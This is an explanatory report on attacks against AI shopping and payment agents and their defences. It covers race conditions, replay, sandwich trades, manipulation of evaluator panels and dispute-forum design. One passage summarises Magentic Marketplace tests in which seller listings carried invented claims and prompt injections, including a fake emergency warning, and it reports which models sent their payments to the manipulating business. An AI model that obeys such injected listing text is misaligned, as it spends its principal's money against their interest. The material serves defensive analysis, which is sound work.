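The 2013 paper used a one-second interval as its example. The published version of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* suggests a tenth of a second, and at that interval the same lead would matter for 10% of arrivals.

The auction also helps in the remaining cases. If several fast traders want the outdated offer, they compete on price rather than arrival time, which pushes the price towards the new value and gives most of the gain to the seller.

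In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues add that firms in a batch market have no reason to sacrifice reliable code for speed, and that regulators get a clearer record of events. A firm whose agents race to respond first likewise has a reason to skip the checks that AP2 leaves to it.

Batch auctions suit markets where many buyers and sellers trade identical things, such as computing time or standard data services. They do not suit a shop that sells cameras at a posted price, but when stock is scarce, a marketplace could collect requests for one second and draw lots among them. In both cases, orders must stay sealed until the interval ends, or the operator could read them and add its own at the last moment.

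### When speed is legitimate competition

Fast traders can object that they have attacked nobody, because the seller freely offered a camera at $45 and somebody accepted. Romero reports that defenders of high-speed trading say it makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in, while critics worry about instability and about investors who cannot afford the equipment.

One way to tell useful speed from harmful speed is to ask whether the gain would survive if the marketplace held all messages for one second and then processed them together. A shop that answers a buyer in two minutes instead of two hours would still win business because the buyer values a prompt answer, but a trader who buys at an outdated price 10 milliseconds before the seller corrects it would gain almost nothing. The early trade brings the price up to date only slightly sooner than the seller would have.

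Some speed advantages are unfair even if they pass this test. A marketplace operator might tell one trader about price changes before the others, or a trader might flood a competitor's server with requests to slow it down. These advantages come from privileged access or interference rather than a faster program, so a threat model should treat them as attacks. Buying at an outdated price is better treated as a consequence of the market's design, unless the rules forbid it.

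### Sandwich attacks on currency conversions

On a public blockchain, other traders can often see an agent's transaction before it takes effect. In a sandwich attack, an attacker trades just before the agent to worsen the agent's price, and just after the agent to collect the profit. The camera buyer would be exposed to this attack if the agent had to exchange one cryptocurrency for another before paying the seller.

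Many automated exchanges hold a pool of two currencies and set the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Suppose a small pool holds 1,000 units each of currencies A and B. Ignoring fees, an agent that sells 50 A would normally receive 47.62 B. The attack changes this as follows:

| Step | Pool afterwards | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sells 100 A | 1,100 A and 909.09 B | 90.91 B |
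| Agent sells 50 A | 1,150 A and 869.57 B | 39.53 B |
| Attacker sells 90.91 B | 1,041.15 A and 960.47 B | 108.85 A |

The agent receives about 8 B less than it should have, and the attacker gains 8.85 A. In a much larger pool, a $50 trade would barely move the price and would not be worth attacking.

Mao and colleagues describe three defences. The agent can set a slippage bound, which cancels the trade if the price worsens beyond a stated limit. If the agent demands at least 47 B, the attacker can take no more than 0.62 B. A tighter bound protects more money but also cancels more trades when prices move for reasons other than an attack. The agent can instead send the transaction privately to the firms that assemble blocks, but must then trust them not to exploit it. An order-flow auction lets traders bid for the right to handle the transaction and returns part of their profit to the agent.

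For the camera, the simplest defence is to keep the $50 in a currency that the seller accepts, so no conversion is needed.

### First offers in Magentic Marketplace

Speed can also decide a sale when no price has changed, because some agents accept the first offer they receive. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this at Microsoft with an open-source simulated market where some agents represent customers and others represent businesses. Customer agents can search, exchange messages and pay, while business agents answer questions and send order proposals.

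The researchers generated artificial data for Mexican restaurants and for building contractors. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features, such as parking. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

Each purchase's score was its value to the customer minus the price. The value was twice the average price of the requested items if the purchase met every requirement, and zero otherwise. For example, a customer whose items cost $11 on average would gain $12 from a suitable $10 meal, but lose $10 on the same meal if the restaurant lacked the required parking.

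When the market gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score. Scores were lower when agents had to find businesses themselves. In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the total score by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

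The order in which proposals arrived affected agents' choices much more than the order of search results did. Agents chose the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time, without waiting for another. The leading models showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results.

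Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times and describe it as an advantage of speed over quality, but their lowest result falls below that range. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. The reported rates depend only on the order of arrival, so they don't show how much better a late offer would have to be to win. Choosing the first of several equal offers does the customer no harm, but an agent that pays immediately has no way to check whether the others are equal.

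A dishonest seller could exploit this without putting any instructions in its listing. If it offers the camera for $49 after one second, it may beat an honest seller who offers the same camera for $38 after five. The buyer's side can prevent this with deterministic code that holds all proposals until a deadline, then either passes them on in random order or compares the prices itself. As in a batch auction, arriving early no longer helps. The deadline has to leave honest sellers enough time to answer.

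Bansal and colleagues also tested whether businesses could attract customers by manipulating their descriptions. The manipulations were invented awards, invented popularity, frightening claims about competitors and two prompt injections. The simple injection was an instruction to choose the business, and the stronger one imitated an emergency warning against its competitors. The researchers measured how many of three possible payments the manipulating business received on average.

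Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually gave the business less than one payment, although the strong injection raised Gemini's average to 1.6 in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much easier to manipulate, and injections often redirected all their payments. Invented awards and false claims of popularity also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

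These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current agents. A model that resists crude tactics may also still be influenced by plausible falsehoods, such as the false stock claims in the previous section, which influenced GPT-5.5. A designer can repeat the timing test on a current model by sending it several offers in random order, including a late one that is clearly better, and counting how often it pays for the first.

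### How one payment token can be spent twice

A race condition is a flaw in which the result depends on which of two nearly simultaneous requests a program handles first. Payment software is vulnerable when it checks a condition and acts on the result later, because the condition may change in between. Louck found such a gap in AP2's sample code. The program checks that a payment token is unused, makes the payment and only then marks the token as used. If two requests pass the check before either marks the token, the program pays twice, so a token meant for one $50 camera could produce $100 in charges.

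Louck measured how often this happens in a reproduction of the token store, with 200 trials in each condition and no real payments.

| Arrangement | Trials with a double payment |
|---|---|
| One worker process | 0% |
| Two processes, 0.1-millisecond gap between check and update | 30% |
| Two processes, 2-millisecond gap | 57% |
| Two processes, synchronized | 100% |

A single worker process is safe because it finishes the check and the update before starting another request. Companies often add processes to handle more customers, which can make a program vulnerable even if it passed its tests with one process. The 95% confidence intervals for the two middle results are about 24% to 37% and 50% to 64%. They do not overlap, so the wider gap increased the risk. The exact rates would differ on other machines.

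A failed attempt is still a valid purchase, so it costs the attacker little. An attacker who makes five purchases, each with a 30% chance of success, has an 83% chance of at least one double payment.

The remedy is to combine the check and the update in a single database instruction that marks the token as used only if it is still unused. The database then accepts one request and rejects the other. Louck tested this with four copies of his defence sharing one database. In each of 200 trials, four requests submitted the same token, and exactly one succeeded. An ordinary lock inside each copy would not have been enough, because it cannot block requests handled by the other copies.

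This order creates a smaller problem. If the program marks the token as used and crashes before paying, the token is lost and the buyer gets no camera. The database should therefore first record the token as reserved, then as used once the payment is confirmed. If the payment's outcome is uncertain, the token should stay reserved until there is evidence of whether the payment went through, as Zhu and Wang recommend for delegated budgets.

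Spending caps need the same protection. If the system checks two $30 requests against an unspent $50 budget before deducting either, both may go through. CoralOS had a fault of this kind, which its developers fixed in version 1.4.0 by putting the check and the deduction under one lock.

Louck's class of nine timing flaws includes an arithmetic error in a budget and a missing limit on message size, so it is broader than its description suggests. These two flaws need ordinary bug fixes rather than a single database instruction.

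Races can also occur before payment. Aviv and colleagues warn that when the shopping agent and the merchant's agent share a tool server, simultaneous updates can leave them with different versions of a cart. The shopping agent may have verified a $45 camera while the merchant's version contains a $49 one. Each cart should have a version number. The buyer's code should sign only the checkout it has just verified, so that any later change shows up in the checkout hash.

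### Reusing a genuine authorization

Replay means presenting a genuine authorization again, or in a setting it was not meant for. An attacker may only need to copy an authorization from a log, without forging a signature or winning a race. Replay can also happen without an attacker, such as when an agent receives no reply to a payment request and sends it again.

An expiry time limits how long a copied authorization remains useful but does not stop someone from using it several times before it expires. A single-use number, or nonce, prevents this because the verifier records the number when it first accepts the authorization and rejects it afterwards.

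The number alone does not prevent an authorization from being used in the wrong place. If a thief presents a stolen authorization before its owner does, the thief's request is the first use. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, therefore combine both protections in a design called ZTRV. Every request from an agent passes through a verifier, which takes these steps:

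1. It checks the signature and rejects an authorization older than a set limit, for example 60 seconds.
2. It computes a hash of the request's context, such as the task, agent, merchant and permitted action, and compares it with the hash in the signed authorization.
3. It records the single-use number in one indivisible operation, and rejects the request if the number is already there.
4. It passes the request to the merchant or payment company.

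Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, tested each protection separately in a simulation.

| Verifier | Same authorization used again | Authorization moved to another context |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Context check added | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| Single-use number added | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Both added | Rejects it | Rejects it |

The complete design stopped every attack and reported no false alarms. Exact checks on a reliable database should produce this result, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The researchers also count an agent's accidental retry as an attack. A live system should instead return the original receipt when the same agent repeats an identical request. Otherwise, the agent may treat the payment as failed and sign a new one.

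Lan and colleagues say that ZTRV needs no change to the mandate format, but the verifier relies on a context hash and a number inside the signed mandate, so whoever creates the mandate has to include them. They also suggest allowing clocks to differ by up to five seconds. The verifier must then keep each number for at least 65 seconds so that it doesn't delete one while it would still accept the authorization.

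The third concerns memory. The researchers report about 12 megabytes at 10,000 requests per second, but their test lasted only 10 seconds. At the same storage per number, a 60-second limit would need about 72 megabytes, which is still small for a payment company.

ZTRV appeared in February 2026, before AP2 version 0.2, so its comparison with "standard AP2" is out of date. According to Aviv and colleagues, verifiers must now reject expired or repeated closed mandates, and the checkout hash ties a payment to one purchase.

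These checks would still accept two closed mandates signed under one open mandate, because each closed mandate has its own number. Stopping the second purchase requires the running record of payments and purchases described earlier.

Aviv and colleagues also find that AP2 does not tie a receipt to the period in which its mandate was valid, so someone might use an old receipt to settle a purchase after the mandate has expired. The payment company should check the original mandate's expiry time and the time of the payment before it accepts the receipt.

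None of these checks helps if a merchant has manipulated the agent into signing a new, valid mandate. Lan and colleagues say so themselves.

### What the safeguards cost in time

Most of the delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to choose a product.

| Safeguard | Added delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One-second batch auction | Half a second on average, one second at most | Arithmetic |
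| Holding proposals until a deadline | Whatever the buyer allows | Buyer's choice |
| Private blockchain transaction | 50 to 200 milliseconds | Mao and colleagues, without a cited measurement |
| Order-flow auction | 300 to 800 milliseconds | Mao and colleagues, without a cited measurement |
| Context check | 0.2 milliseconds | Lan and colleagues' simulation |
| Single-use number | About 1 millisecond | Lan and colleagues' simulation |

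Lan and colleagues report that ZTRV takes about 3.7 to 3.8 milliseconds in total, but 2.5 milliseconds of this is signature verification, which AP2 requires anyway. The extra protection therefore adds about 1.2 milliseconds. These figures exclude much of what could slow a live system, such as a shared database on another continent.

The camera buyer is offline and will not notice a delay of a few seconds, so every safeguard that applies to the purchase is worth having. A firm that trades computing time might object to waiting for a batch, but much of the reason it values speed is to win the races that batching is meant to end.

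A short expiry time leaves less time for replay, but it can make an honest purchase fail if a merchant is slow or a tool stalls. The two AP2 mandates can have different limits. The open mandate might last until Friday, giving the agent time to find a camera, while each closed mandate expires a minute or two after the agent signs it. If a closed mandate expires unused, the agent can sign another, but only after the credential provider confirms that the old one did not result in a payment.

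## Disputes: how a party is kept from getting a ruling

Suppose the agent stays within its mandate, the payment goes through once, and the parcel contains a toy instead of a camera. The buyer needs somebody to decide who is right and return the money. The seller keeps the $50 if nobody hears the dispute, so a dishonest seller can profit without winning it.

Arbitration denial means keeping a party from getting a fair and timely ruling on a dispute. The term is not standard. Lawyers would call much of this access to justice, and security analysts cover it under several other headings. For instance, the six attacker goals of Aviv and colleagues include falsely denying a purchase and preventing an authorized one, but not preventing a ruling.

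A party can lose access to a ruling in five ways:

- There is no forum for the dispute, or the party lacks standing, the right to bring a case there.
- The evidence is missing.
- The deadline has expired.
- The case costs more to bring than it is worth.
- The decision-maker is corrupt.

Sellers can be victims too, for example when a buyer's chosen evaluator rejects good work.

### When a $50 complaint is worth filing

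Suppose a forum charges $20 to file a complaint and refunds the fee only to winners. Preparing the complaint also takes $10 worth of the buyer's time, which nobody repays. If *p* is the chance of winning, the buyer's expected gain is

50*p* − 20(1 − *p*) − 10 = 70*p* − 30

Filing pays only if *p* is above 30/70, or about 43%. More generally, with an amount *V* at stake, a fee *F* lost on defeat and unrecoverable effort *E*, filing pays only if

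*p* > (*F* + *E*) / (*V* + *F*)

A buyer with an 80% chance of winning expects to gain $26, so they should file. Each of the five routes changes one of the terms in that calculation.

| Route | Example | Effect on the sum | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forum or standing | The agent paid by a method without a dispute process | *p* is zero | Allow only payment methods that have one |
| Missing evidence | The seller has deleted the listing | *p* falls from 80% to 40%, and the buyer expects to lose $2 | Keep copies outside the seller's control |
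| Expired deadline | The time limit passes while the buyer is offline | *p* drops to zero on that date | Start the clock at delivery, and let the agent pause it |
| Unaffordable cost | The forum raises its fee to $60 | The buyer needs a 64% chance instead of 43% | Cap fees at a small share of the price |
| Corrupt decision-maker | One evaluator in five always sides with the seller | *p* falls from 80% to 64%, and the expected gain from $26 to $14.80 | Draw evaluators at random from a vetted pool |

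The effort required to file can block a claim even if the fee doesn't rise. Once a buyer's unrecoverable effort is worth $50, even a buyer who is certain to win gains nothing by filing. A seller could therefore block claims without formally refusing any, by demanding a notarised statement or a long video call.

The calculation also assumes that the loser pays. If the seller has disappeared and the buyer can expect to collect only $30 of the $50, the required chance of winning rises to 60%. Holding the payment until the complaint period ends removes this problem.

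A dishonest seller can profit by cheating many buyers out of amounts too small to be worth disputing individually. If a thousand buyers each give up on $50, the seller keeps $50,000. A marketplace can counter this by combining identical complaints into one case. If 200 buyers split the $600 cost of a case, each risks $3 to recover $50, so filing is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 6%.

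### Fair defeats and false denials

A buyer who presents evidence on time to an honest forum and loses has not suffered arbitration denial, even if the forum made a mistake. If every unwelcome result counted, the term would only mean losing. A marketplace can look for denial in its own records by counting the complaints that expired undecided and checking whether buyers of cheap goods complain about the same fault less often than buyers of expensive ones.

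Repudiation is a different abuse. The buyer approves the mandate, receives the right camera and then claims never to have authorized the purchase. In this case the seller needs the ruling, and missing evidence helps the buyer.

The signed mandate helps the seller but may not settle the dispute. If the agent's provider signed it on the buyer's behalf, the seller also needs the provider's record of how the buyer gave consent.

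A fee that only losers pay can deter false denials if the evidence is good. With the $20 fee and $10 of effort, an honest buyer with an 80% chance of winning expects to gain $26, while a liar with a 10% chance expects to lose $23. If poor records give both a 50% chance, both expect to gain $5 and will file. Raising the fee would then deter honest buyers as much as liars, so a marketplace should improve its records before it raises its fees.

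### What AP2's records leave unproved

Aviv and colleagues list seven accountability threats, five of which concern gaps in dispute evidence. One of these is the imitation consent prompt described earlier. Two other threats they identify, unproved checks and outdated keys, also weaken evidence in a dispute.

| Gap | Consequence in a camera dispute | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence is missing, and AP2 cannot prove it ever existed | The seller denies sending a message about the camera's condition | Number the messages and include in each a hash of the one before |
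| Nobody logged each role's decisions or what happened at the consent screen | The buyer can't show that the screen said $50, and the seller can't show that it said $80 | Have the trusted surface keep a signed copy of each screen |
| A verifier leaves no proof that it ran its checks | The credential provider says it checked the payee, and nobody can confirm it | Have verifiers sign the result of each check |
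| Nobody recorded how the agent normally behaves | A purchase by a compromised agent looks like any other | Log tool calls and their timing outside the agent |
| Deletion rules destroy records | The merchant deletes the order before the buyer complains | Keep dispute records until the time limit passes, then delete them |
| Nobody can verify an old signature | The merchant has replaced its key, and no record shows that the old one was valid | Store the key's status on the day of signing with the receipt |

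A hidden seller behind a marketplace causes similar trouble, since the records may name only the marketplace.

Keeping a hash of each record with a third party is cheap and reveals little, and it prevents anyone from altering a record unnoticed. But a hash can't restore a record once every copy is lost. The party best placed to keep a record may also benefit from losing it. A forum can deal with this by announcing in advance which records each party must keep, and presuming that a missing one would have favoured the other side.

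Designers can easily overlook these gaps. STRIDE-GPT, the automated checklist tool that Aviv and colleagues used for comparison, missed four of their seven accountability threats, a higher share than in any other group. Aviv and colleagues rated none of the gaps in dispute evidence as high-risk. Their scores give half the weight to factors such as an agent's unpredictability, which by default does not count for failures of old evidence, so the ratings may understate the harm to someone who later has to prove a case. The researchers did not measure how any of these failures would affect a card network's handling of a dispute.

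### Card chargebacks and how an agent can lose them

A chargeback returns a card payment through the banks. The buyer complains to the card's issuing bank, which claims the money back from the merchant's bank. The merchant can accept the claim or contest it with evidence, and if the two banks still disagree, the card network can decide. Time limits vary with the network and the complaint, but buyers usually have months. Merchants often pay a fee, but buyers normally don't.

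With no fee and the same $10 of effort, a claim is worth filing for the buyer at a 20% chance of winning. Dishonest buyers also benefit from the lack of a fee, since a false claim that takes $2 worth of time is worth filing at a 4% chance. Merchants already fear more disputes and chargebacks for reasons outside their control, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), a Greek report on proposals by six banks.

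Chargebacks suit familiar complaints, such as a parcel that never arrives or contains a toy. They work less well if the agent misread the request and bought a genuine action camera, because the seller delivered what it sold under a mandate the buyer had signed. The agent is at fault, but the firm that runs it takes no part in an ordinary chargeback between the two banks. American Express's agent purchase protection covers some of these mistakes. It launched in April 2026 and was the first from a card scheme, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

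An agent can also lose the buyer the right to a chargeback by using a payment method that doesn't offer one. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* reports a warning from the six banks that agents may steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections. Banks earn money from cards, so they have an interest in the warning, but the risk exists regardless. A merchant could offer $2 off for payment in a cryptocurrency, and an agent told to find the lowest price might accept, leaving the buyer with nowhere to take a dispute. The simplest defence is to connect the agent only to payment methods with a dispute process. A buyer who allows others should count the lost protection as part of the price. If one $50 purchase in 20 goes wrong and a chargeback would recover the full amount, the protection is worth up to $2.50 per purchase, more than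 the discount.

### Four attacks on escrow evaluators

Mao and colleagues describe four ways to corrupt an escrow evaluator's decision:

- **Bribery:** the seller secretly pays the evaluator to approve bad work. A marketplace can require evaluators to post a deposit and lose it for misconduct. As with sellers' deposits, the expected loss has to exceed the bribe. Keeping the evaluators' names secret until they rule makes them harder to approach.
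- **Sybil clusters:** one party registers many evaluators, so that some of its own are likely to be chosen. The marketplace should verify who is behind each evaluator, because a low deposit will not deter someone who expects to control many rulings.
- **Collusion:** the same party runs both the seller and the evaluator. Monitoring for evaluators with unusual approval rates can reveal this, but only after they have ruled on a number of cases.
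- **Substitution:** on a public blockchain, an attacker sees an evaluator being assigned and gets a transaction in first to insert another. A random draw that nobody can predict and anyone can verify prevents this.

Under ERC-8183, the draft escrow standard described at the start, substitution is less of a danger because the client names the evaluator when creating the job. But the client can name itself or a friend, and have good work rejected after receiving it. Because a rejection is final, a seller should refuse jobs with an evaluator it does not trust.

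Mao and colleagues count collusion against escrow among the more speculative of their 12 attack types. They list only the documents that define the two escrow designs as direct support. These documents show where an evaluator could cheat, but not that any evaluator has done so.

### How much a larger panel helps

Suppose 20% of the evaluators in a large pool are corrupt and the marketplace draws them at random. A single evaluator is corrupt in 20% of cases. A panel of three has a corrupt majority if two or three members are corrupt, which has a probability of

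3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or 10.4%. With seven members, the figure is 3.3%.

| Corrupt share of the pool | One evaluator | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 3.3% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% |

The second row shows the effect of a Sybil cluster. If a pool has 100 evaluators, 20 of them corrupt, and an attacker registers 100 more, 60% of the pool is corrupt. A larger panel is then more likely to have a corrupt majority, so checking who may join the pool matters more than the size of the panel. Cost also limits panel size for a $50 camera, since seven evaluators at $1 each would use 14% of the purchase price.

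These figures assume that members fail independently, which may not be true of panels of language models. Mao and colleagues point out that the same attack can defeat every checker built on the same model, and that redundant checks fail together if they share a weakness. If seven evaluators run one model and a misleading photograph deceives it, all seven are likely to approve the toy.

In the extreme case, the seven always fail together, and a 20% failure rate stays at 20% whatever the size of the panel. If they fail together in half of all cases and independently in the rest, the panel goes wrong in

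0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 3.3% ≈ 11.7%

of disputes. That is worse than three independent evaluators.

A seller can prepare for such a panel by privately testing evidence on the same model until it works. Mixing models from different developers makes this harder. Models differed widely in Louck's payment tests, which suggests that mixing could help, though those models were not judging disputes. Mao and colleagues also suggest using secure hardware to attest to evaluators' independence. This can show that two evaluators run on separate machines, but identical models tend to make identical mistakes even on separate machines. A marketplace can measure shared mistakes directly by giving evaluators cases with known answers and counting how often they make the same errors.

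### ADRP, a proposed protocol for disputes

In *ADRP*, Stone (2026) proposes an Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol that addresses all five routes in some way. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Stone, of the company SwarmSync.AI, submitted it as an individual, and it expires in March 2027 unless someone renews it. Stone says the protocol needs a 90-day trial before general release.

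ADRP sorts disputes into two classes because a record of what an agent did doesn't prove that the result was what its principal ordered. Code decides disputes that depend on records, such as those over a broken signature or an expired authorization. Arbitrators decide disputes about quality, ambiguity or fitness for purpose. Both sides agree to a pool of arbitrators before the purchase in a signed arbitration mandate.

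Version 0.1 covers only business purchases within the United States, so the camera buyer would qualify only by buying for a firm. The lowest of its three tiers has no dispute window at all. In the middle tier, a $50 purchase would work as follows:

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Notice a problem | The agent may send a warning, which has no binding effect |
| File | Only the principal or an authorized delegate may file, within 72 hours |
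| Pay | The fee is 10% of the price, here $5, and winners get it back |
| Get a ruling | A panel of AI arbitrators has four hours |
| Appeal | Either side has 12 hours and pays 1.5 times the original fee |

The losing side also pays the arbitrators' fee, which would be $1 here. If filing takes $10 of effort, it is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 29%, a lower threshold than in the $20 example. Cost is therefore one of ADRP's better features for small firms, although buyers still get better terms from a chargeback.

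#### Silence as approval

If nobody files a dispute within the window, the seller gets the money. This default makes sense because most buyers are satisfied and never reply, so waiting for each one to approve would delay payment to many honest sellers.

A 72-hour dispute window gives a dishonest seller a reason to deliver when the buyer is unlikely to look. A parcel that arrives on Friday evening could sit unopened until Tuesday, after the window has closed. A seller who records the parcel as delivered when it leaves the warehouse could use up the window before it arrives. The window should therefore start when the courier confirms delivery, and it should be longer for buyers of physical goods than for buyers of data.

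ERC-8183 does the opposite and refunds the client by default when the job expires, which gives the client a reason to stall or to bribe the evaluator to stay silent. Neither default is safe for both sides. For physical goods, a marketplace could release the money by default but extend the hold whenever the buyer's agent reports a problem.

#### Filing by principals only

Under ADRP, agents may flag a problem, but only principals may file a complaint. Stone bases this rule on US law, in which an agent carries out a transaction without becoming a party to it. The rule also stops an attacker who manipulates a shopping agent from using that agent to file hundreds of false complaints.

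Principal-only filing has a drawback when the principal is away. The agent may notice at once that the parcel's product number doesn't match the order, but its warning expires after 72 hours unless the principal confirms it. A principal can appoint a delegate in advance, such as an outside lawyer or a compliance team (Stone's examples), but a small firm is unlikely to hire either over a $50 camera. Letting the agent pause the deadline once, without starting a case, would protect a buyer who is offline and keep the benefit of principal-only filing.

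#### Limits and contradictions

Some of ADRP's safeguards could themselves keep a party from getting a hearing. To prevent harassment, Stone suggests limiting each principal's filings to 0.5% of its transactions over the past 30 days. Taken literally, this limit means a principal would need 200 transactions in that period before it could file one complaint. Allowing every principal a few complaints regardless of its transaction volume would fix this.

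The draft also requires four of five arbitrators to agree before a panel can override the delivery record. This protects sellers well. If 20% of arbitrators are corrupt and act independently, only 0.7% of panels have four or more corrupt members. But two corrupt members can block a buyer's justified claim, and 26% of panels have at least two. Stone recommends choosing arbitrators with different operators, jurisdictions and model providers, which helps with shared failures, but SwarmSync would still control the pool.

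A party can also exploit the random draw by withdrawing before the evidence stage if it dislikes its arbitrators, recovering 75% of the fee and filing again. On a $50 purchase, each new draw would cost $1.25, if the filing limit allowed it. A refiled complaint should therefore go to the same panel.

If the arbitrators miss their deadline, the buyer gets a refund under one part of the draft, while another part recommends holding the money and appointing a new panel. The second rule is better because a dishonest buyer could win under the first by overloading the arbitrators.

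Stone's worked example shows how hard fair allocation is. A buyer's agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, but the buyer meant Portland, Oregon. The request named no state, and the panel finds the agent's choice reasonable. The panel still orders the hotel's side to return $175, although nothing in the example suggests the hotel did anything wrong. It would be better to charge the operator of the buyer's agent, since that agent caused the mistake.

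Stone acknowledges other limits. The draft does not promise that a court will enforce its arbitration agreements or that code will settle most disputes. It also relies on the mandates of AP2 version 0.1, so an implementer would need to adapt it to the current version.

### Proposals from arbitrators and banks

The other proposals are less detailed but come from institutions that already handle disputes. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* introduces a paper by the association's president, Bridget McCormack, and David Fischer of the company Integra Ledger. Their framework covers four questions: who is behind an action, for whom they act, what the parties agreed, and what authority the agent had. Arbitrators need these answers in almost any case about an agent's purchase, and the evidence gaps in AP2 would leave some of the questions unanswered.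 The framework does not cover whether the goods met the terms, whether a $50 claimant can afford a hearing, or whether the arbitrator is honest.

ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published their principles on 22 September 2026. In their report, the six banks criticise unclear liability and write that "disputes processes do not involve all relevant parties across the value chain", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). InfoCom reports that they want every party involved to take part, and liability to fall where the risk or error entered.

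Under that principle, similar complaints about the camera would have different outcomes. The merchant would pay for sending a toy or writing a false listing, and the agent's operator would pay for misreading an accurate one. Applying the principle requires a record of where the mistake happened. The banks therefore want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). That record would cover more than AP2's mandates and receipts do.

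A fuller record also holds more private information. The banks propose that each firm see only what it needs, which could mean that the merchant sees the buyer's original request only if a dispute makes it relevant.

The principles are voluntary and have no timetable. The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* reports that a further paper will explain how to apply them. Until that paper appears, the principles leave open who bears small losses. Banks have a commercial interest in the answer because it might shift more of the cost to merchants and technology companies.

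| Process | Who can start it | Cost of filing over $50 | Who decides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card chargeback | The cardholder, through the bank | Usually none | The banks, then the card network | The agent's operator takes no part |
| ADRP | The principal or a delegate | $5, refunded to winners | An AI panel from a vetted pool | Excludes consumers and is untested |
| ERC-8183 | No separate dispute process | None | The named evaluator | No appeal |
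| Banks' principles | Open | Open | Open | No rules for applying them yet |

### What a simulated market suggests about complaints

The calculation at the start of this section implies that people will not use a forum that costs too much. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested a complaint system in a simulated market of 18 trading agents. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 and were instructed to maximise their own gains. Each agent could produce one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. A partner could accept a trade and keep both sides' goods.

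The simulation ran for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules. After round 50, Ng and Shen added four agents programmed to cheat, then four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150. The scores below are the average honest agent's total gain.

| Rules | First 50 rounds, before the added cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Optional mediator that carries out both sides of a trade | 359 | 1,556 |
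| Agents may drop and choose trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator that detects and fines cheats | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 852 |
| Agents may pay to punish others | 189 | 685 |

Filing a complaint cost one point. If the adjudicator upheld it, the victim received three points and the cheat paid five. If the complaint was false, the filer paid another two points. Ng and Shen conclude that the fee and the risk of a fine kept agents from complaining, so cheats rarely faced a penalty.

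Ng and Shen's explanation is only partly convincing. If winners did not get the fee back, filing was profitable whenever the chance of success was above 60%. The adjudicator checked complaints against a public record of trades, so a genuine victim should have been almost certain to win. The agents may have overestimated the risk. The complaint market was also well behind in the first 50 rounds, before they added any cheats, which suggests that the rules interfered with ordinary trading too.

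Each set of rules was tested in only one run, so chance may explain some of the differences. In a second experiment, Ng and Shen wrote six versions of an attack on the mediated market. The most effective version reduced the honest agents' score by 13.3%, but the first version raised it by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that the attackers in the first version accidentally gave honest agents more chances to trade, but normal variation between runs could also produce a rise that large. The gap between mediation and complaints is much larger than either change, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

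The mediator did best because nobody could cheat in a trade it carried out, and using it was free. A marketplace can offer the same protection for digital goods by releasing the file and the payment together, but not for physical goods such as a camera, because no program can guarantee what is in a parcel.

The regulator is the more useful model for physical goods because it acted without waiting for a complaint and did better than the complaint system. If the courier's record shows that no parcel arrived by the agreed date, a marketplace could likewise give the seller a few days to object and then refund the buyer automatically. The buyer would pay no fee, spend no time and have no deadline to miss. If a parcel arrives with a toy inside instead of the item ordered, the buyer would still need to file a complaint, but the agent could prepare it with the order, the saved listing and the buyer's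 photograph, so the buyer would only have to approve it.

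## Which failures to defend against first

A marketplace cannot build every defence at once, so it has to decide, for example, whether its engineers should work first on double payments, misleading listings or refunds. Researchers have proposed several orders of priority, which put different failures first.

### How AIVSS scores a threat

Aviv and colleagues rank their 48 threats to AP2 with the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), published by OWASP, a non-profit that issues guidance on software security. AIVSS combines two numbers, each from 0 to 10.

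One number comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for the severity of software flaws. A CVSS score rises with the ease of an attack and with the damage it does. The other number, the agent score, adds up ten features that can make an attack on an agent worse. Each feature counts 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is partly present and 1 if it is fully present. As Aviv and colleagues apply it, the formula is

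AIVSS = 0.97 × (CVSS + agent score) / 2

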